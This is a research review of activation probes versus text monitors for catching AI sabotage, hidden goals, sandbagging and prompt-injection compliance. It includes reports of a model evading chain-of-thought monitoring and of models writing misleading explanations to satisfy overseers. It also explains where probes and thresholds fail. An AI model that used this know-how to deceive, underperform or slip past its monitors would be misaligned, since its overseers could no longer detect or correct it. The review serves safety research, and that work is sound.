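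However, the text monitors read the agent's actions but not its chain of thought, because Hollinsworth and colleagues expect the written reasoning of future models to become less useful. The study therefore doesn't show that probes beat monitors that do read the chain of thought, such as the kind OpenAI relies on. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as monitors, but these did worse than open-weight models because their providers blocked too many of the requests.

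The text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt either. If the instruction to sabotage was there, it affected the activations and gave the probes information that the text monitors lacked. The researchers partly controlled for this by counting the steps before the sabotage began as harmless, so a probe that merely detected the instruction would have raised many false alarms.

False alarms are still a concern, as the researchers acknowledge. They set each threshold on the same data they tested it on, so the results are probably slightly optimistic. The 1% false alarm rate also applies to each step, so if the errors were independent, an honest agent that took 50 steps would have a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). In BashArena, where runs are long, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down, but an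 engineer monitoring real agents wouldn't know in advance what to ask about.

### Lies that look the same as the truth

The study also included the stricter kind of test, with eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version recommends a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to users whom the system prompt identifies as business customers. The researchers asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, removed its reasoning, and used a probe to classify the denials. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on seven of these models.

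In one comparison, a Bird Labs model and another model both denied having a particular goal, in transcripts with the same structure. One denial was a lie, and the probe distinguished it from the honest one with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor that read only the denials couldn't have done this, so activations can contain information that a model's answer doesn't.

This test doesn't show whether they contain anything that the chain of thought doesn't. To be sure of their labels, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and the honest denials that it had cleared. A monitor could therefore have caught every lie in the test by reading the reasoning.

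A simpler method did as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" before it answered. Across the eight models, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. These probabilities don't appear in the text, but a developer can read them without training a probe.

The probe's performance also depended on the role the model was playing. When the system prompt listed the user as being on the free plan, the Bird Labs model behaved normally and still denied having the goal. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught only 2% of these denials, no better than chance. The researchers suggest the model in this role may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who never put the model into the business-customer role would have missed the problem.

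Another test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. Every probe design reached at least 0.98 on all models except the smallest. But a Claude model labeled the answers by reading them, so a text monitor with the right background knowledge could have caught these lies too. The probe is useful here if the only available text monitors repeat the same falsehoods.

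### Does a monitor need the original activations?

If a model's activations reveal something about its decision that the text doesn't, a monitor should do better with activations recorded as the model decides than with activations from a later rereading of the same text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this.

They gave models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. The user also hinted at an answer. The monitor had to work out whether the hint had changed the model's mind:

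$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ q_c \neq q^* \ \text{ and } \ q = q^*$$

Here $q^*$ is the hinted answer, $q$ is the model's answer with the hint, and $q_c$ is its answer without the hint. If the hint is "in the wrong" and the model agrees, $y$ is 1 when the model would have said "not in the wrong" without the hint, and 0 when it would have said "in the wrong" anyway. The researchers kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and they turned off its written reasoning, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the hint changed the answer.

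The monitor was a small set of extra weights that the researchers switched on after the conversation ended. It could use all of the model's stored activations, which made it much more powerful than a linear probe. The researchers trained one version on the original activations and others on activations from altered replays of the conversation. Their baseline used only how strongly the model preferred its answer, since a model that barely prefers the hinted answer is more likely to have been swayed by the hint.

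| What the detector uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's preference for its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Activations from a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Activations from the same words, pasted into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Activations from the same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
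| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations gave the highest AUROC for every model, but beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. So most of the information the monitor needed was still available when the same model reread the same words. The original activations helped more on examples where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had mattered. On these examples, the baseline's AUROC fell by as much as 0.275.

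This is evidence that a monitor doesn't have to observe a model while it acts, at least for this task. It doesn't show that a text monitor would do as well, because even the altered versions used the target model's own activations. The finding is also compatible with the hidden-goal results. The Bird Labs goal is stored in the model's weights, so it would still be present when the model reread the conversation, but a different model reading the same text would have no information about it.

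Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying the exact text through the same model worked almost as well as using the live activations. This is mildly encouraging for a laboratory that wants to test probes on recorded incidents. But their task required one-word answers and no reasoning, and the results might differ for a long agent run.

### Factual errors and insecure code

Models' own probabilities predicted their factual errors better than linear probes did in *Detection Without Correction*. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven small models 500 trivia questions and tried to predict which answers were wrong, using either a linear probe or the average probability the model had given to the words of its answer.

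This confidence measure did better than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For the largest Pythia model, it scored 0.761 and the probe scored 0.660. The abstract gives a larger gap of 0.157, which doesn't match these figures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.752 and 0.671.

A probe can work before the model has written anything, while the confidence measure needs an answer. But the early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.630 for the Qwen model. None of the models had more than about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Still, it shows that a comparison between a probe and a text monitor can leave out a method that takes little compute and would have beaten the probe.

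*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) found a small advantage for probes in checking code. To test whether a model reviewing someone else's program has noticed a flaw that it doesn't report, Wiryadi trained linear probes on four types of security flaw and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probe scored the vulnerable function and the repaired version in each case.

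The probes scored the vulnerable version higher in 61–67% of cases, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. When Wiryadi asked the same models for a written verdict, they gave the same one for both versions 72–97% of the time. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the model had reasoned about the code picked out the vulnerable version more often than the written verdicts did, in 45–58% of cases. The probe was significantly better than this for only one of the five models, so comparing the probes only with written verdicts would overstate their advantage. Choosing the riskier of two functions is also easier than deciding whether a single function is safe, which a live monitor would have to do.

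### Which tools help an auditor?

An auditor usually has to suspect a behaviour before they can train a probe to detect it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for forming that suspicion on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Most of the researchers were Anthropic fellows or staff. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russian interests, and made four versions of the model for each behaviour. Two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, the models then received different kinds of training against confessing.

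The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each run it had at most one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. In the best tools, which used only text, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the tool had the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, 53.2% when it had the target write the user's next message, and 51.6% when it supplied the first words of the target's answer. Without the second model, these techniques did no better than chat.

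Tools that used activations did worse. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to misconduct they hadn't learned, and the agent followed these false leads.

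The text tools may have done better partly because of how the researchers trained the models. Continuing raw text worked best on models trained with documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because the models reproduced text from those documents. The same shortcut helped auditors find the Oxford documents in Anthropic's auditing game. On the models trained with example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

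Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 8 runs when latents for AI governance and criticism of government guided its questions, and in 15 with either of two text tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue raw text. A tool can also distract the agent. When given summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

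The agent can also fail to turn evidence into the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Someone who already knows the answer can easily see that the clue is relevant, so tests that check only whether a tool's output contains relevant evidence will overstate the tool's usefulness. A more capable agent might make better use of the same latents.

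### The probe that investigators didn't believe

Human investigators had a similar problem in an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify the sandbagging models.

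One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Its mistakes looked like the weaker model's ordinary mistakes, and the investigators found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Probes trained to detect deception gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many tests, but the investigators didn't trust the probes. They put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at 25% and wrote that it was the only model that should be deployed. In this first phase, they classified one of the five models correctly.

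The investigators had reason to doubt the probes and couldn't tell which high scores reflected deception. The other team had trained two models to overuse double negatives, which falsely triggered the probes. Probes on the second sandbagging model, Oak, didn't work at all. A harmless model also had raised scores, which later turned out to come from a comparison set that was too small and narrow.

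In the second phase, the team trained the models on a single correct answer to a test. Cedar's results rose sharply, so they raised their estimate for it to 96%. They still classified only two of the five models correctly. The training also improved some harmless models, and the team ran out of time to try it on every test. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders after the exercise and found some suspicious latents, but they couldn't say whether these would have changed the outcome.

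Cedar is the best example in these studies of activations giving a correct warning when the transcripts gave none. But it is only one model, and its makers trained it directly to underperform, so it never had to write down a plan to do so. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might reveal this in its chain of thought.

### If the written reasoning becomes less useful

That possibility made the question more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of chain-of-thought control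 rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra also uses a looped design, which lets it repeat some internal computation before it writes the next token, so more of the work can happen without appearing in the text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

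On 24 November, the news site Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had similar worries about unreleased models, citing more than two dozen sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Some internal models had reportedly concealed how they reached their answers or written misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. These accounts give no test results and don't explain how staff learned that the explanations were misleading. If staff compared the explanations with what the models did, then they caught the problem by reading text and actions.

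There is a good case for continuing to rely on text. OpenAI points out that Astra's evasions occurred mostly when testers had instructed it to evade. The company has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model planning a long attack would probably still have to write much of the plan down. Its tool calls and network traffic also leave records, whatever it writes in its chain of thought. A text monitor can also quote the passage it flagged, which gives investigators something to check, whereas Cedar's investigators had only a high score and didn't believe it.

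OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, a model that puts less incriminating information there would receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will stop serving its purpose within a year. OpenAI has not made so strong a claim. It has extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power, but it says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

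None of the studies here tested probes on misconduct that a good chain-of-thought monitor had missed. OpenAI is well placed to run this test because its monitoring system already runs probes before a monitor model that reads the reasoning. It could have people investigate a sample of the cases that the probes flagged most strongly but the monitor model cleared.

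## What makes a probe hard to rely on once it is running?

Most of the results in the previous section are AUROC scores, which measure how well a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. A company that uses a detector also needs a threshold for flagging cases, and every harmless case that scores above it takes a reviewer's time or interrupts a customer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that a probe can rank cases well and still have no threshold worth using.

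### What counts as one alarm?

A probe's false positive rate depends on whether engineers count tokens, turns or whole tasks. As with the sabotage probes in the previous section, a low rate per step can add up over a long task. At 5% per step, a harmless ten-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. If they aren't, the chance can range from 5%, if the same 5% of tasks trigger a false alarm at every step, to 50%, if every false alarm falls in a different task. Testing more steps doesn't reveal the rate per task unless engineers also record which task each step belongs to.

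Published refusal rates don't show how often individual users are refused. In Anthropic's weapons trial, 0.05% of queries would have been refused. Those refusals would probably fall mostly on people who ask about biology or chemistry, so a few users would see many and most would see none. If refusals fell on queries at random instead, a user who sent 200 queries would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one.

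### Setting a threshold

Engineers usually set a threshold by looking at the scores of harmless cases and choosing a value that few of them exceed. If a threshold would really flag 5% of harmless tasks, the chance that none of $m$ independent harmless tasks exceeds it is $0.95^m$. This falls below 5% only when $m$ reaches 59. With fewer examples, even a threshold at the highest harmless score seen so far can't guarantee a false positive rate of 5% or less with 95% confidence. In general, the number needed is

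$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false positive rate and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a rate of 0.1%, it is about 3,000.

A large AI company can easily find 3,000 harmless tasks. But the tasks have to be independent, so ten runs of the same task count as one, and they have to resemble the tasks the monitor will later check. Both conditions are harder to satisfy for a new kind of agent.

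Even with plenty of examples, there may be no good threshold. Suppose 92 of 100 harmless cases score 0.2 and the other eight score 0.9, while every harmful case scores 0.7. A harmful case outranks a harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful cases also flags the eight harmless ones that score 0.9. If the company accepts at most five false alarms per 100 harmless cases, it has to set the threshold above 0.9, where it will catch none of the harmful ones.

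### An audit of four monitors

Gao tested monitors in four settings, setting thresholds for false alarm budgets of 5% and 10% on one group of cases and then applying them to another. The monitors in this table combine a probe with a predictor that uses only text and other visible information:

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
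|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| Whether a web agent will fail at its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The web agent's monitor raised no alarms because it had only 23 independent harmless examples, and even a 10% false positive budget requires 29. Gao did not report this as a perfect false positive rate, which would have been misleading.

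Activations did help in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, the text-based predictor alone caught 38% of the high-stakes requests and 61% of the refusals.

The planted instructions come from AgentDojo, a test in which an agent uses tools and an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output. Just after the agent receives that output, the probe reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the agent, and predicts whether the agent will do what the attacker wants. Because the agent's choices are partly random, Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit. The agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 38 of the 82 cases.

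A probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the threshold for a 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. A probe on the last token caught 20 at the 10% budget, but it raised false alarms in 14 (18.7%) of the 75 cases that included a harmless attempt. The text-based predictor did about as well, with 22 caught and 15 false alarms.

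The excess of false alarms is unlikely to be due to chance. If the cases used to set the threshold had been like the test cases, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only about once in 570 tries. The two groups had the same agent and software and differed only in the users' tasks, so a fairly modest change in what people ask for can apparently make a threshold invalid.

AUROC can also lead engineers to choose the wrong probe. When Gao trained the refusal probe specifically for low false positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% budget failed.

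Gao's study is small and covers only settings that Gao chose. Its AgentDojo test fell two harmful cases short of the minimum set in advance, so the exact rates deserve little weight. The study doesn't show that live probes at the large laboratories have the same problem. A shadow deployment on real traffic, like Anthropic's, directly measures how often a system would flag users, and a random sample of unflagged traffic, like OpenAI's, can reveal some of what the system misses. Both measurements describe only the traffic at the time, so engineers have to repeat them when the traffic changes. Attackers who adapt to a probe can make it less reliable than any of these tests suggest.

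### Does an added instruction help?

A probe that recognises unfamiliar attacks should be less affected when the traffic changes. Tillman and Mossing had found that probes often work better after an added question, but they had not found which part of the question helps. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested this on three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Both authors work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

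They added a short text after the user's message, read the activations at its last token, and then removed it from the model's memory so it couldn't affect the reply. This avoids processing the whole prompt again. They varied one element of the added text at a time. One version was an irrelevant fact about the ocean, and another was an instruction to read the message carefully. Others asked the model to classify the message, either with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" or as malicious or benign.

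The researchers used 13 datasets, nine of which contained attacks, and tested each probe only on datasets it had not been trained on. The table gives the average change compared with no added text. AUROC changes are in hundredths, and the last three columns give the change, in percentage points, in the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Added text | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Gemma | Caught, Llama | Caught, Qwen | Caught, Gemma |
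|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as the real ones, so David and Fomin conclude that most of the benefit comes from asking the model to classify at all. But the real labels mattered at the strict threshold. On Llama, they raised the share of attacks caught from 31% to 51%, while the meaningless labels lowered it. The researchers would have had no reason to prefer the real labels if they had looked only at AUROC.

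The explanation is less convincing for probes that read the whole prompt, as Google's do. Across the paper's 24 combinations of model, layer and probe design, adding text about classifying messages as malicious or benign raised AUROC by an average of 0.012, and adding the irrelevant fact about the ocean raised it by 0.009. Most of the gain for these designs therefore seems to come from adding text, regardless of its content. The paper doesn't report how many attacks these probes caught at a strict threshold, and it tested only chat messages, not long agent transcripts.

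### What happens when the model changes?

A probe can also fail when the traffic stays the same but the company updates the model. The probe in the first section had weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and constant $-1$, and it gave a suspicious token with activations $(1.5, 0.2, 0.8)$ a score of 0.90. Suppose that after an update the same token has activations $(0.6, 0.9, 0.8)$. Its score falls to 0.43, so the probe no longer flags it at a threshold of 0.5. The updated model may distinguish harmful requests just as well as before, but along a different direction from the one the probe measures.

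Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

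| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, losing at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of their tests. Probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe lost that much in 8% of theirs. A small loss in AUROC could also come with a larger practical loss. The probes for harmful prompts lost a median of 0.024 AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

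These percentages come from 2,520 tests, but many are near-duplicates that use the same fine-tuned model with a slightly different probe. The percentages don't show how likely a probe on Claude or Gemini is to fail after an update, but they support Duan's advice to retest every probe after any fine-tuning.

The damage was usually repairable. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. An engineer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix $A$ that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and keeps the old probe:

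$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot A x' + b)$$

Here $x'$ is the list of activations from the updated model. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the loss counted as a repair, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original AUROC of about 0.855.

Duan tested only updates that left the model's architecture unchanged. An entirely new model usually requires collecting labelled activations, choosing a layer, and fitting and validating another probe, according to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026). The paper instead represents each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference texts. This list of angles has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another.

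On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing. But on a dataset of harmful conversations, AUROC was 0.864 after transfer, compared with 0.965 for a probe trained on the target model. A loss of that size would matter a lot at a strict threshold. A transferred probe might be useful in the first days after a release, while engineers train a replacement.

When the monitored model is replaced, misuse probes are easier to retrain than misalignment probes. A request for attack code is harmful whichever model receives it, so engineers can reuse the labelled prompts and only have to run the new model on them. A label such as "the model deceived the user" often describes one model's behaviour, and the new model may behave differently, so the old labels may not apply. Engineers also have to set a new threshold for both kinds of probe.

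A model's weights change constantly during training, so developers would need to recheck a probe repeatedly. This may be one reason OpenAI reportedly doesn't use probes on its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. If developers train a model against a probe's outputs, the model may learn to evade detection by the probe instead of behaving better.

### Who can check a probe?

Customers of a closed model can run their own text monitor on its inputs and outputs, but they depend on the developer to build a probe, retest it after updates and report honestly how well it works.

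Most outside auditors have been in a similar position. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluations often covered only a model's final version, shortly before release. Such a test can't show whether the company's monitors cover all of its internal use or how staff respond to an alert.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in went further, but the three outside researchers had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

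OpenAI announced a larger programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive versions of a model from different stages of training, source code and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The four assessors have different tasks:

- *Apollo Research* will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.
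- *Goodfire* will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish its findings.
- *METR* will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- *Transluce* will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

METR's assessment seems the most likely to produce an independent judgment of OpenAI's monitors. But if frontier training runs don't use probes, a study of the largest run may provide little evidence about how the probes perform.

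Critics argue that the access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

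Anthropic has promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's and named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already had a business partnership. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have such a partnership.

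No outside reviewer appears to have published error rates for a live probe at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. An assessor could estimate these rates without access to the activations. Gao's audit, for example, recomputes its results from saved scores, thresholds and records of which attempts belong to the same case. A laboratory could give an assessor similar records and the transcripts for a random sample of flagged and unflagged tasks, and let the assessor decide which tasks were harmful. The assessor would still have to confirm that the scores came from the probe in use, and would miss any deception that the transcripts don't reveal.
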